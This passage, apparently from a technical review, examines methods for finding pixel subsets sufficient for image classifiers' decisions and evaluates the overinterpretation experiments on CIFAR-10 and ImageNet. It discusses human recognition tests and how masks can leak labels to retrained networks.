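The program still runs the network on the restored pixels before it stops, so every set it returns reaches τ, but the set may be larger than necessary. In the four-pixel model, the gradient ranks the pixels correctly, and blocks of two give the right answer, A and B. With blocks of three, the program masks D, C and B together and then A. When it restores the blocks in reverse order, A alone reaches only 0.881, which is below τ, so the program restores the other three pixels at once and returns the whole image.

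The method can make further errors on real networks. A gradient describes the effect of fading a pixel slightly, but masking removes the pixel entirely, which can have a different effect. Two pixels may also carry the same information. Each then seems dispensable while the other is visible, so the method may remove both in one block. It also needs the network's gradients, whereas the original search needs only its outputs.

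### Searching by region

ReX needs even less information from the network than the original search does. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, based it on a formal theory of what it means for one event to cause another. It can work with nothing but the name of the top class, which may be all that a commercial system reveals. It proceeds in five steps:

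1. ReX divides the image at random into four rectangles and runs the network on every combination of them, masking the others.
2. It gives each rectangle a score called its responsibility. This is 1 divided by the number of rectangles in the smallest combination that includes it, keeps the class and has none to spare. In the examples in *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part that is enough by itself scores 1, and each member of a necessary group of five scores 1/5. A part that makes no difference scores 0 and drops out.
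3. It divides the responsible rectangles into four again and repeats the test. If two rectangles are needed together, it keeps one fully visible while it divides the other. It normally stops when the pieces contain fewer than 10 pixels.
4. It starts over with new random divisions, 20 times by default in later work, and averages the scores. Each piece shares its score equally among its pixels.
5. It restores pixels to a masked image, the most responsible first, until the original top class returns.

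A single division may not show which part of the image matters. If the important part is in the exact centre, the network may need all four rectangles, which then get equal scores. ReX therefore tries another division. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, one division gave only a crude map. Repeated divisions revealed two important areas, one on either side of the person, and after 100 divisions the area around the rear tyre stood out.

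The number of network runs ReX needs grows in proportion to the number of pixels rather than its square. This efficiency depends on the assumption that the most important pixels lie inside the most important regions. Chockler and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when unimportant pixels surround important ones, but report that they haven't seen this in practice. The assumption matters here because the sufficient pixels the SIS search finds in CIFAR-10 images are mostly scattered dots. ReX could miss such a pattern and return a more compact one that is also enough for the decision.

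ReX also has a weaker test for "enough", because the class only has to win. In the four-pixel model with two classes, that means a confidence above 0.5. A alone has a confidence of 0.881 and B alone 0.731, so both have a responsibility of 1, and ReX would stop after one pixel where the SIS search returns two. With 1,000 classes, a class can win with a very low confidence. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that a network labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The pixels that are enough to restore the label give it a confidence of only 0.04. Pixels that restore a label with so little confidence are weak evidence of overinterpretation, which by definition involves a confident decision. Kelly and Chockler therefore let the user set a minimum confidence, as a fraction of the original.

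Rathore and Tadepalli look for several sufficient sets of pixels in each image, each of which must keep 90% of the original score. They first divide the image into patches of similar pixels, then use a beam search, which follows several promising combinations at once instead of only the best. They translate the results into named parts, such as a bird's head, wing and beak, and look for short rules that cover many images.

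This makes the results easy to read, but it can hide overinterpretation. When Rathore and Tadepalli describe how the parts are arranged, they leave out relations that involve the background because they don't consider them meaningful, and they report that the rules then cover fewer images. Someone checking whether a network relies on backgrounds would want to see the omitted relations.

### When the other pixels can be anything

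All of these searches test whether a set of pixels is enough for the decision when the other pixels are replaced in a particular way. Logicians who study classifiers use a stricter standard. They define an abductive explanation as a minimal set of features that guarantees the decision whatever values the other features take.

The pair A and B is enough when C and D are masked, with a logit of 4. If C and D can instead take any colour, and the worst colour of each lowers the logit by 1, the logit can fall to 2 and the confidence to 0.881, so A and B are no longer enough. Adding C to the set fixes its contribution at 0.5, and even the worst colour for D then leaves the logit at 3.5. The abductive explanation is therefore A, B and C.

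The strict explanation contains the pair of pixels that was enough against the baseline. Every strict explanation contains a set that is enough against the baseline, because the baseline is one of the colours it has to hold for. A lemma by Kelly and Chockler states the reverse, that the stricter set lies inside the weaker one, but this example contradicts it.

Kelly and Chockler also consider an intermediate standard, in which each of the other pixels is either masked or keeps its original value. The worst case for A and B is then C masked and D visible, which gives a logit of 3 and a confidence of 0.953, so the pair passes.

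A real network can fail even this milder test. In one photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels was enough for ResNet-50 to classify the image as a ladybug. When Kelly and Chockler restored a few more pixels from the same photograph (10 in one place in their paper, 20 in another), the classification changed to a young newt, even though ResNet-50 classified the whole photograph as a ladybug. A classifier is called non-monotonic if restoring more of the original picture can undo its decision.

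Only the strict standard would justify saying that a network recognises traffic lights by the sky whatever else is in the picture, but it is very hard to test. A single pixel can take about 16.8 million colours, and the number of possible pictures multiplies by that number with every pixel added. Logic-based methods can avoid trying every picture, but they need the classifier written as explicit rules, and they are usually fast only if it is also linear or monotonic.

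The standard may also be too demanding for photographs. Under it, the outline of a plate is enough for "pizza" only if the network still classifies the picture as pizza when the rest is filled with a panda, or with noise designed to fool the network. Chockler and colleagues decided against the standard because they expected it to produce much less intuitive explanations.

Xing and Lagniez offer a compromise for point clouds, the sets of three-dimensional points that laser scanners produce. They call a set of parts sufficient if the predicted class stays the same in at least a chosen share of random replacements of the other parts. In the four-pixel model, suppose C and D each lower the logit by 1 or leave it unchanged, with equal probability. Keeping A and B then preserves the class in three cases out of four, so they are sufficient if the required share is 70% but not if it is 90%.

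Their program divides an object into parts and uses a logic solver to propose combinations of them. It tests each combination on random replacements until the result is statistically clear. If a combination fails, the program also rules out every smaller combination inside it. If one passes, the program looks only for smaller ones. When none remain, it can certify that it has found the smallest combination that passes. The certificate is valid only if adding parts never undoes a decision, and the ladybug example shows that it can in image classifiers. In that case, removing parts one at a time shows only that no single part is superfluous, which is also what Proposition 1 shows for an SIS.

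### Why there is no fast exact method

Chockler and colleagues proved that it is inherently hard to check whether a given set of pixels is both sufficient and minimal against one baseline. Checking sufficiency takes a single run of the network. Minimality is harder to check because 50 pixels have about 10^15 subsets, and in a non-monotonic classifier a subset that isn't sufficient may contain a smaller one that is.

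Checking whether a sufficient set of pixels is minimal is co-NP-complete. Anyone who finds a smaller sufficient set can quickly prove that the original was not minimal. Nobody knows a quick way to confirm in every case that a set is minimal, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

The proof converts a known hard problem, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true, into the problem of checking whether a sufficient set of pixels is minimal. Each true-or-false variable in the formula stands for a pixel that is either visible or masked. The classifier is built to say "yes" when either the formula is true or every pixel is visible, but not both. If nothing makes the formula true, the classifier says "yes" only to the full image, so the full image is a minimal sufficient set. If something does make it true, either a smaller set is enough or the full image itself gets a "no".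 A fast check for minimality would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether a formula can be made true.

Chockler and colleagues also proved that a pixel's exact responsibility is intractable to compute, which is why ReX averages over random divisions of the image. These results concern the worst case over all possible classifiers, so the computation may be easier for a particular network, and it is very easy for a logistic model. Still, they are the reason the available programs return sets that are sufficient but only approximately minimal.

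Kelly and Chockler extend the result to sets that must be sufficient against several replacements, and conclude that this makes the problem no harder in theory. Their proof assumes that a computer can quickly check a set against all the replacements, which is reasonable for a short list. But they also include abductive explanations, for which the list contains every possible picture, and it isn't clear that the assumption holds there.

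### Pixels the decision cannot do without

A sufficient set may still be unnecessary, because the rest of the image may be enough without it. Kelly and Chockler define a necessary explanation as a minimal set of pixels whose masking changes the decision while the rest of the image stays visible. In the four-pixel model with a threshold of 0.9, masking A alone lowers the confidence to 0.622, and masking B alone lowers it to 0.818. Each pixel is therefore a necessary explanation, although neither is sufficient by itself.

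A complete explanation is a set of pixels that is enough for the decision when everything else is masked, and masking the set changes the decision. The pair A and B qualifies. To find such sets in photographs, Kelly and Chockler go down the ReX ranking, at each step comparing a picture that shows only the highest-ranked pixels so far with one that shows everything else. The search ends when the classifier gives the first picture the original class with enough confidence and the second a different class.

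The class predicted for the masked picture can help show what the masked pixels contributed. Masking the complete explanation for a colobus monkey, which included its muzzle, changed the network's prediction to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The rest of the picture was enough to identify a monkey, and the masked pixels determined which kind. Masking the complete explanation in the washbasin photograph changed the prediction to "toilet seat".

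Some pixels change the classifier's confidence but not its decision. The complete explanation for the washbasin had a confidence of 0.757, higher than the full photograph's 0.6. Kelly and Chockler added more pixels, which they call adjustment pixels, until the confidence matched the original, which took 82% of the image. C and D are the adjustment pixels in the four-pixel model, because A and B alone give a confidence of 0.982, and it returns to exactly 0.971 only when both C and D are restored.

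A complete explanation is better evidence of overinterpretation than a sufficient one. If the complete explanation for "traffic light" contained only sky, the network would give that answer from the sky alone and fail to give it from the rest of the photograph, even with the traffic light still there. That failure still depends on the baseline, because a large patch of flat colour in place of the sky might confuse a network that had been using the light.

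Both kinds of explanation work less well when a class means that something is absent. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about brain scans that a network labels as tumour-free. Covering parts of such a scan is a poor way to find out why the network gave it that label, because there may be no particular region that supports it.

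When the network finds no tumour in a scan, a program can search for a change that would make it label the scan as showing one. The program finds the most similar scan that the network labels as a tumour and uses ReX to extract the pixels responsible for that label. It then shifts a small patch of the first scan towards those pixel values, step by step, until the network's label changes. The altered patch doesn't have to look like a real tumour, because the program is built to expose cases where a change that no doctor would recognise as disease alters the diagnosis.

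## Tests on images with 90 to 95 percent of their pixels removed

A search for sufficient pixels explains one network's decision about one image. If the pixels it finds look like nonsense, that may only be a quirk in how the network responds to a mostly blank image. To test whether such pixels carry real information about the classes, Carter and colleagues reduced the images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to small subsets of their pixels, then trained new networks on those subsets alone.

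### Choosing which pixels to keep

Carter and colleagues start with a network trained on whole images. They run BackSelect, or its faster gradient-based version, on every training and test image, keep the pixels it removes last, and mask the rest. They keep 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, or about 51 of 1,024. In ImageNet images they keep 10%, or about 8,900 pixels for Inception v3 and 5,000 for ResNet50, which takes smaller images. Because the share is fixed, an image may keep more or fewer pixels than the network needs to reach a given confidence.

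The ranking uses the network's confidence in the class it predicts, whether or not that class is correct. If the network misclassifies a cat as a dog, the search keeps the pixels that favour "dog", but Carter and colleagues still count "cat" as the right answer. Ranking by the true class would have leaked information about the correct answer into images that the network had misclassified.

They then ran two tests. In one, the original network classified the test remnants without any further training. In the other, new networks learned only from the training remnants, with the true labels, and then classified the test remnants. Carter and colleagues repeated both tests with pixels chosen at random.

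### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 experiments used three convolutional architectures. ResNet20 has about 270,000 parameters, ResNet18 has 11.2 million despite having fewer layers, and VGG16 has 14.7 million.

| Network and images | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, whole images | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |
| Original network, its own 5% remnants | 92.48% | 94.76% | 93.27% |
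| New networks trained on those remnants | 92.49% | 94.96% | 92.60% |
| Original network, random 5% | 9.98% | 10.08% | 10.02% |
| New networks trained on random 5% | 50.25% | 51.27% | 53.66% |

The original networks were almost certain to do well on the reduced images made from their own confidence scores. Backward selection masks pixels in whatever order keeps confidence highest, so the last 51 pixels usually preserve the network's answer, even when it is wrong. The networks' average confidence was also 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points higher than on whole images. Carter and colleagues take this increase as a sign of severe overinterpretation, but the search tends to raise confidence in any classifier, as it did in the four-pixel logistic model.

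The newly trained networks are better evidence because they were not used to choose the pixels. The new ResNet18s still came within about a fifth of a percentage point of the accuracy on whole images, so something in the remnants predicts the class across thousands of unseen pictures. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels reached only 51.27%, so backward selection keeps far more usable information than random selection does. That score is still five times what blind guessing would get, so even 51 random pixels can reveal a lot about a photograph. The five new ResNet18s scored almost identically, with a standard deviation of 0.04 points, but all five learned from remnants selected using a single original network.

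The pattern also held on other test images. On CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 images that other researchers gathered in much the same way as the original dataset, ResNet18 scored 88.89% on the whole images, and the new networks trained on remnants scored 89.49% on the remnants. Networks usually do worse on this set than on the original. On test images that researchers had corrupted with noise, blur and other distortions, ResNet18 scored 75.08% and the new networks scored 75.25%. The original network also determined which pixels remained in these test images.

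Networks could learn from remnants chosen by a different architecture. Carter and colleagues tried all six pairings of one architecture to choose the pixels and another to learn from them, and accuracy ranged from 92.05% to 94.88%. ResNet20s trained on a ResNet18's remnants scored highest, above the 92.52% that ResNet20 achieves with whole images, even though the whole images contain every pixel in the remnants. The extra accuracy must come from the ResNet18's selection, either because it removed distracting pixels or because the choice of pixels reveals part of the label.

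These results are harder to apply to networks that classify complete pictures. The new ResNet18s classified only 20.86% of whole images correctly, and the new VGG16s 41.63%. Carter and colleagues point out that whole images are far out-of-distribution for a network trained on remnants, and that such a network may not rely on the same features as one trained on whole images. The retraining experiment shows that very few pixels can provide a predictive signal, but not how much of an ordinary network's accuracy depends on that signal when the rest of the picture is visible.

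### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, the outcome depends heavily on the network:

| Network and images | Inception v3 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, whole images | 77.21% | 76.13% |
| Original network, its own 10% remnants | 73.87% | 45.14% |
| Original network, its own 15% remnants | 76.15% | 61.06% |
| Original network, its own 20% remnants | 76.75% | 68.35% |
| New networks trained on the 10% remnants | 71.37% | 65.71% |

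Inception v3 lost about three percentage points of accuracy when 90% of each image's pixels were removed, and ResNet50 lost 31. The search is meant to preserve the network's classification, so ResNet50's drop means that the search often failed to do this with only 10% of the pixels. This may be partly because the gradient-based ranking only estimates the effect of masking pixels. Carter and colleagues discuss Inception v3 in the main article and give the ResNet50 figures in the supplement.

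"Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies" describes the loss of accuracy in new networks trained only on the selected pixels as minimal. This is fair for CIFAR-10 but generous for ImageNet, where the new networks scored 5.8 percentage points below the original Inception v3 and 10.4 below the original ResNet50. Choosing the pixels carefully also mattered much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, since networks trained on a random 10% of pixels scored only seven to ten points lower than those trained on the selected pixels.

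The new ResNet50s were 20 percentage points more accurate on the reduced images than the original network used to select the pixels. The reduced images evidently contained information that the original network could not use, probably because it had never been trained on images with so many missing pixels. A DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, learned just as well from the same ResNet50-selected pixels and reached 65.67% accuracy.

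The remnants also lose information about every class except the network's first choice. Inception v3's five best guesses included the right label for 93.53% of whole images but only 83.43% of its own 10% remnants, while the accuracy of its first guess fell by only three points. This is probably because backward selection preserves only the pixels that support the first guess. When that guess is wrong, the method tends to remove the evidence for the right label along with the background.

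Carter and colleagues also applied the search to a vision transformer that classified 83.9% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and relates them all to one another instead of sliding filters across the picture. The researchers show an example of a pixel subset that was enough for 90% confidence and suggest that the transformer overinterprets too. But they report no average subset size, retraining or human test for it, so the example shows only that such subsets exist for at least one transformer.

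### Whether overconfidence explains the results

Neural networks are often more confident than their accuracy justifies, which might explain why a network can be 99% confident when it sees only 26 scattered pixels. To check this, Carter and colleagues calibrated one CIFAR-10 network of each architecture by temperature scaling, which divides all the class scores by the same constant before the network converts them to probabilities. This leaves the predicted class unchanged but can bring the confidence closer to the actual share of correct answers. They chose the constant using half of the test set and measured the result on the other half. For ResNet18, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 2.49 to 1.00 percentage points.

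They then searched again for pixels sufficient for 99% confidence. ResNet18 needed 3.54% of the image on average (about 36 pixels), up from 2.53% (about 26). ResNet20 needed 2.94%, up from 2.36%. The subsets still looked meaningless. Poor calibration therefore explains little of the effect in these two networks.

For VGG16, the calibration control includes only 23 images. Before calibration, the network was at least 99% confident about 9,048 of the 10,000 test images, but afterwards it was that confident about only these 23. Their sufficient subsets averaged 8.26% of the picture. The control is also limited for networks in general, because temperature scaling corrects confidence on ordinary images, and a network may remain far too confident about an image that is mostly blank.

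The retraining experiment is Carter and colleagues' better answer to the objection. Accuracy depends only on which class a network ranks first, so the new networks' confidence does not affect their scores. Overconfidence in the original network might affect which pixels it keeps, but it would not explain how another network can learn the classes from those pixels.

### Pixels that work for only one network

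Networks trained on whole images usually misclassify remnants that another network classifies correctly. Carter and colleagues gave three other networks the 5% remnants that a ResNet18 had classified with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, got 25.8% right, a ResNet20 got 29.2%, and a VGG16 got 27.5%.

Carter and colleagues conclude that CIFAR-10 contains many statistical patterns that a flexible network might learn to use, and that the data leaves the choice between them "highly underdetermined". This fits the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues found in retrained copies of ResNet-50. The variety of usable patterns also explains why Carter and colleagues expect a group of networks to depend less on any one pattern than a single network does.

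Another possible explanation is that two networks may use much the same features in whole photographs but react differently to the removed pixels. Each search selects the remaining pixels to suit one network, and a picture with 95% of its pixels set to the average colour is unlike anything the networks were trained on. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Carter and colleagues also write that the remnants "did not contain model-specific features". They base this on the retraining results, which show that any of the architectures can learn to classify the remnants by training on them. This is consistent with the failure to transfer, because networks trained only on whole images mostly haven't learned to use the information in another network's remnants.

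No direct repeat of the retraining experiment seems to have been published from 2024 to 2026, although researchers have compared sufficient pixels between networks. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* reports that the sets of sufficient pixels differ in size and position between architectures. The closest recent counterpart to the transfer test is *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026), which compares ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network. Their program gradually adjusts a mask to leave as little of the picture visible as possible while keeping the network's output close to the original. It fills the hidden parts with blurred and distorted versions of the same picture, and the mask also has to work after random cropping, rotation and changes of colour.

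The masks for the two networks shared only 13 percent of the total area they covered. Masks from repeated runs on the same network shared about 60 percent, so randomness in the program doesn't account for the difference.

Yet each network's mask largely worked for the other, even though the two networks' sufficient pixels were quite different. Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels in 100 ImageNet pictures and estimated the missing ones from their neighbours. With the transformer's mask, the average probability given to the right class was 58.8% for the transformer and 53.6% for ConvNeXt. With ConvNeXt's mask, it was 67.7% for ConvNeXt and 60.3% for the transformer.

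This result is much milder than the fall from 94.8% to 25.8%, but the method of filling the gaps probably explains some of the difference. Pixels scattered at random gave an average probability of 43.9% for ConvNeXt and 51.6% for the transformer, because the program that fills the gaps can reconstruct much of the photograph from neighbouring pixels. When Carter and colleagues left the gaps at the average colour, a random 10% of pixels was nearly useless to the original ImageNet networks. The two experiments used different networks, datasets and measures, so the newer one doesn't overturn the older, but it suggests that the failure to transfer on CIFAR-10 is partly due to leaving the gaps unfilled.

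### What people could recognise

To test the part of their definition that concerns human judgment, Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to assign reduced images to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, that their networks had classified correctly with at least 99% confidence. They made three versions of each image, with 5%, 30% and 50% of the pixels. About a third of the reduced images came from each network architecture.

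| Pixels kept | Average human accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% | 4.8 points |
| 30% | 40.0% | 2.5 points |
| 50% | 68.2% | 3.6 points |

People can barely recognise images with only 5% of their pixels left. The four volunteers gave about 77 right answers out of 400 (19.2%), where guessing would have produced about 40. People get roughly 94% right on whole CIFAR-10 images. Four people is a very small sample, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

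The results for the 30% and 50% versions are harder to interpret. The volunteers saw all 100 pictures with 5% of the pixels, then the same pictures with 30%, then with 50%, so practice and memory may have contributed to the improvement. Even with half the pixels, people were wrong almost a third of the time, which suggests that the gaps themselves interfere with human vision, especially in such tiny pictures. Carter and colleagues nevertheless use the strong correlation between the number of pixels and human accuracy to argue that a network with larger sufficient subsets probably overinterprets less.

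Other kinds of sufficient sets can be easier to recognise. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) searched for small sufficient regions made of whole patches instead of separate pixels. It found three to six such regions in each picture that a ResNet-101 labelled "Egyptian cat", and they often showed a left or right eye or ear.

### A fairer comparison between people and networks

The gap between 19.2% for people and about 95% for networks exaggerates the difference between them. The new networks had trained on tens of thousands of labelled images with most of their pixels removed, and the volunteers had seen none. The original network had not trained on such images either, but the search had chosen the pixels to preserve that network's answers.

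Much like the other networks in the transfer test, the volunteers had learned from whole pictures and then received pixels chosen for another classifier. Those networks scored between 25.8% and 29.2%, and the volunteers did only slightly worse. The comparison is rough, because the networks classified the full test set, while the volunteers classified only 100 images that had been easy for the original networks. Much of the 75-point gap exists because the volunteers had not trained on the reduced images and saw pixels that the search had kept for a network.

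*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) showed that the choice of pixels can strongly affect such a comparison. Earlier researchers had cropped or coarsened photographs until most people could no longer name the object. At the final step, human recognition dropped by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, while machine recognition dropped by only 0.14 on the same crops. The earlier researchers took this as evidence that machines lacked features essential to human recognition. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure but let a network determine which crops to keep, and the network's recognition dropped by 0.99. People and networks both have a point at which losing a little more detail makes an object unrecognisable, but they reach it on different crops.

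Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, used the parts of ImageNet pictures that players of an online game had marked as important for recognising the object. They revealed between 1% and 100% of those pixels against a scrambled background and asked 199 participants to decide within about half a second whether the picture showed an animal. They also compared people's choices with saliency maps from 84 networks. The best match reached only 38% of the agreement between people, and networks more accurate than that one generally matched people less well. This supports the view that people and networks favour different parts of a picture, and the evidence does not depend on pixels that a search had fitted to one network.

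A low score may also reflect the test more than the ability of the people taking it. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* summarises the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, how well someone does on a given task, and competence, the underlying ability. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) tested whether people could make sense of images that other researchers had called unrecognisable. The images were artificial patterns that AlexNet, an influential early convolutional network, confidently labelled as familiar objects. Participants saw each of 48 patterns with two labels, the network's and a random one, and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For 45 of the 48 patterns, they chose the network's label more often than the random one.

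The choice of labels mattered a great deal. In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone offered all 48 labels at once and reported that 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the average participant had agreed with the network on only about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance. Participants counted towards the 88% if they matched the network on just two of the 48 images, and by that measure, about 45% of blindfolded people would also have agreed with it.

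Dujmović and colleagues then repeated the test with more difficult alternatives. For example, an orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" now came with the alternatives lighter, missile and table lamp, which can all contain a similar curve. Agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%. People had mostly been using colour and simple shapes to rule out unlikely labels. Carter and colleagues explain their volunteers' above-chance score similarly.

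These experiments used artificial patterns, so they don't directly measure what people can see in a photograph with most of its pixels removed. They do show that how meaningless an image is to people is a matter of degree and depends on the question, since a person who can't name an image may still choose correctly between two labels. People can also be sensitive to changes that look insignificant, as Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. But a weak hint that helps someone eliminate a few options doesn't justify 99% confidence in one class.

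How well people would do if they could practise on labelled remnants is still unknown. They might improve, since participants in Zhou and Firestone's experiment with eight images that looked like television static matched the network more often as the trials went on.

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, give a reason to expect less. They trained people and convolutional networks to sort artificial figures into five categories. In one experiment, both the overall shape and a coloured patch at a particular position identified the category. People learned the shape and ignored the patch, even when every training image had the patch and only 80% had the category's shape. When later experiments removed the useful shape, people still failed to learn from such local features, even after being told what kind to look for. The networks readily used local features and relied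 on them more as these became more predictive.

The patches were clearly visible and much simpler than the patterns in a CIFAR-10 remnant, so people would probably find the remnants harder still. But people get far less practice in a short experiment than a network gets from a whole training set. Training would probably narrow the gap between the volunteers and the new networks, but given these results, people would be unlikely to come close to 95%.

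## Whether the choice of pixels gives away the label

Carter and colleagues treat the success of the retrained networks as proof that the remaining 5% of pixels hold a real signal about the class. The most serious objection is that the positions of those pixels may encode a prediction made from the whole image, because the search chose them to support the class predicted by a network that had the whole image. There are about 10^87 ways to pick 51 of 1,024 pixels, and ten of these selections are enough to encode ten classes. A new network could therefore learn to identify the class from the pixels' positions and ignore their colours. This problem is called label leakage through the mask, and *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) had already mentioned that retrained networks gain cues from the positions of missing pixels.

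*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case of such a code in L2X, a method that trains two networks together. The first network receives a whole image and selects pixels, and the second names the object from those pixels alone. On images of handwritten digits, the pair was right 96.0% of the time with a single pixel out of 784. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits, so the first network must have recognised the digit and signalled its answer by the pixel's position. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same single pixels to a network trained on randomly masked digits, where the choice of visible pixels didn't depend on the digit. It got 11.4% right, about the same as guessing. On chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones, the same check, which they call EVAL-X, lowered L2X's score from 75.0%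 to 54.0%.

The two L2X networks could develop a shared code because they were trained together. The networks that Carter and colleagues used were not trained to send signals, but their choice of pixels could still give away the label by accident. If the search tends to leave one arrangement of pixels for ships and another for dogs, a new network can learn the difference from tens of thousands of labelled masked images. Jethani and colleagues warn that this can happen in any test that retrains a network on masked images.

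### Separating the mask from the colours

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) worked out how the mask can contribute to a retrained network's accuracy. They use mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the average number of bits that A reveals about B. The more bits a masked picture reveals about the class, the higher the accuracy a network can generally reach. If x′ is the masked picture, C the class and M the mask, then:

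I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The vertical bar means "given", so the three terms on the right are:

- I(C;x′|M), what the picture adds for someone who already knows the mask, which in practice means the colours of the visible pixels.
- I(C;M), what the mask reveals by itself.
- I(C;M|x′), what the mask adds for someone who already has the masked picture. Rong and colleagues call this term the mitigator, because it offsets the mask's contribution.

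The equation holds because the picture and the mask together reveal the same amount whichever one you count first.

Rong and colleagues give the example of a task with two equally common classes, "object on the left" and "object on the right". Suppose a program masks the object. If it paints the hole grey, the position of the hole reveals the class. The colours add nothing, the mask reveals 1 bit and the mitigator is 0, so the picture reveals 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy even though the object is gone. If the program instead fills the hole so well that nobody can find it, the picture reveals nothing. The mask would still reveal 1 bit to anyone who had it, so the mitigator is 1 and the sum is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

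The remnants in the overinterpretation experiments resemble the grey version. Every masked pixel has the average colour, which real pixels almost never match exactly, so a network can easily tell which pixels remain. Rong and colleagues confirmed this for the same kind of filling on CIFAR-10, where a small network with three convolutional layers learned to separate masked pixels from original ones with almost no errors. The mitigator is then close to zero, so almost nothing offsets what the mask reveals about the label.

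They also measured how well a mask alone predicts the label. They computed masks for CIFAR-10 with eight saliency methods and trained a ResNet-18 on only the masks. One method's masks gave almost 80% accuracy, the highest of the eight, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. They then filled the masked pixels with a weighted average of the neighbouring pixels plus a little noise, instead of a fixed colour, which made the mask much harder to detect. With the fixed colour, ranking the saliency methods by masking the most important pixels first gave an order unrelated to the one from masking the least important first (a correlation of −0.01). With the new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61.

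The 80% figure doesn't apply directly to backward selection. A saliency method may mark the outline of an airplane, which is a meaningful feature, whereas the pixels that backward selection leaves in CIFAR-10 images are mostly scattered dots. But the figure shows that pixel positions in this dataset can be enough for high accuracy.

### Why backward selection leaks at least a little

In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) proved a rule for when a selection gives nothing away: the probability of choosing a particular set of features may depend only on the values of the features in that set. If changing a hidden feature could change the selection, the selection reveals something about that feature.

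They illustrate the problem with two independent features, each 0 or 1, and a label that is their sum. Predicting the label should require both features, but a selector that knows both can get by with less:

| First feature | Second feature | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | First feature only | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | Second feature only | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | Second feature only | 1 |
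| 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

The selector hides 62.5% of the values, but someone who knows the scheme can predict every label correctly without seeing any of them. Which feature is visible determines the label.

Backward selection breaks the rule too. In the four-pixel model from the section on search algorithms, a search that keeps two pixels keeps A and B. If C's colour had contributed 2.5 to the logit instead of 0.5, the search would have kept A and C. So a remnant that shows A and B also reveals that C contributed less than B. Failing the test shows only that some information leaks, which is true of almost any method that compares pixels before choosing. Oosterhuis and colleagues found no existing method that passed, so they designed one that uncovers features step by step, basing each step only on what it has already uncovered.

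The class that guides the selection also matters. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proved that a selection guided by the true label can make part of the data predict that label better than all of the data does. In its example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital, and the discharge note says the patient denies chest pain. If the method hides the word "denies", the chance appears to be 80%.

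Carter and colleagues avoided this form of leakage by choosing pixels based on the predicted class. Such a selection can't, on average, reveal more about the true label than the whole image does, because the prediction itself comes from the image. But Jethani and colleagues also proved that it can make the predicted class look more likely than it is. The CIFAR-10 remnants might therefore leak the original network's prediction, which for a ResNet18 is correct 95% of the time.

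### Accuracy follows the network that chose the pixels

Carter and colleagues didn't measure this leak, but their accuracy figures give a clue about it. They don't draw the inference that follows.

Suppose the remnants do give away the original network's guess. On the training images, that guess is presumably almost always the true label, since networks of this kind usually fit their training images nearly perfectly. A new network would therefore learn to read the guess and repeat it. On the test images, it would be right about as often as the network that chose the pixels, whatever its own architecture. The results for CIFAR-10 look much like this:

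| Pixels chosen by | That network on its own remnants | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.48% | 92.49% | 92.53% | 92.47% |
| ResNet18 | 94.76% | 94.88% | 94.96% | 94.88% |
| VGG16 | 93.27% | 92.05% | 92.57% | 92.60% |
| Nobody (whole images) | – | 92.52% | 95.17% | 93.69% |

The three architectures' scores differ by up to 2.65 percentage points on whole images, but by at most 0.55 on remnants chosen by the same network. VGG16 scores 94.88% on the pixels that a ResNet18 chose, compared with 93.69% on whole images. ResNet18 is the best of the three on whole images but scores only 92.57% on the pixels that a VGG16 chose.

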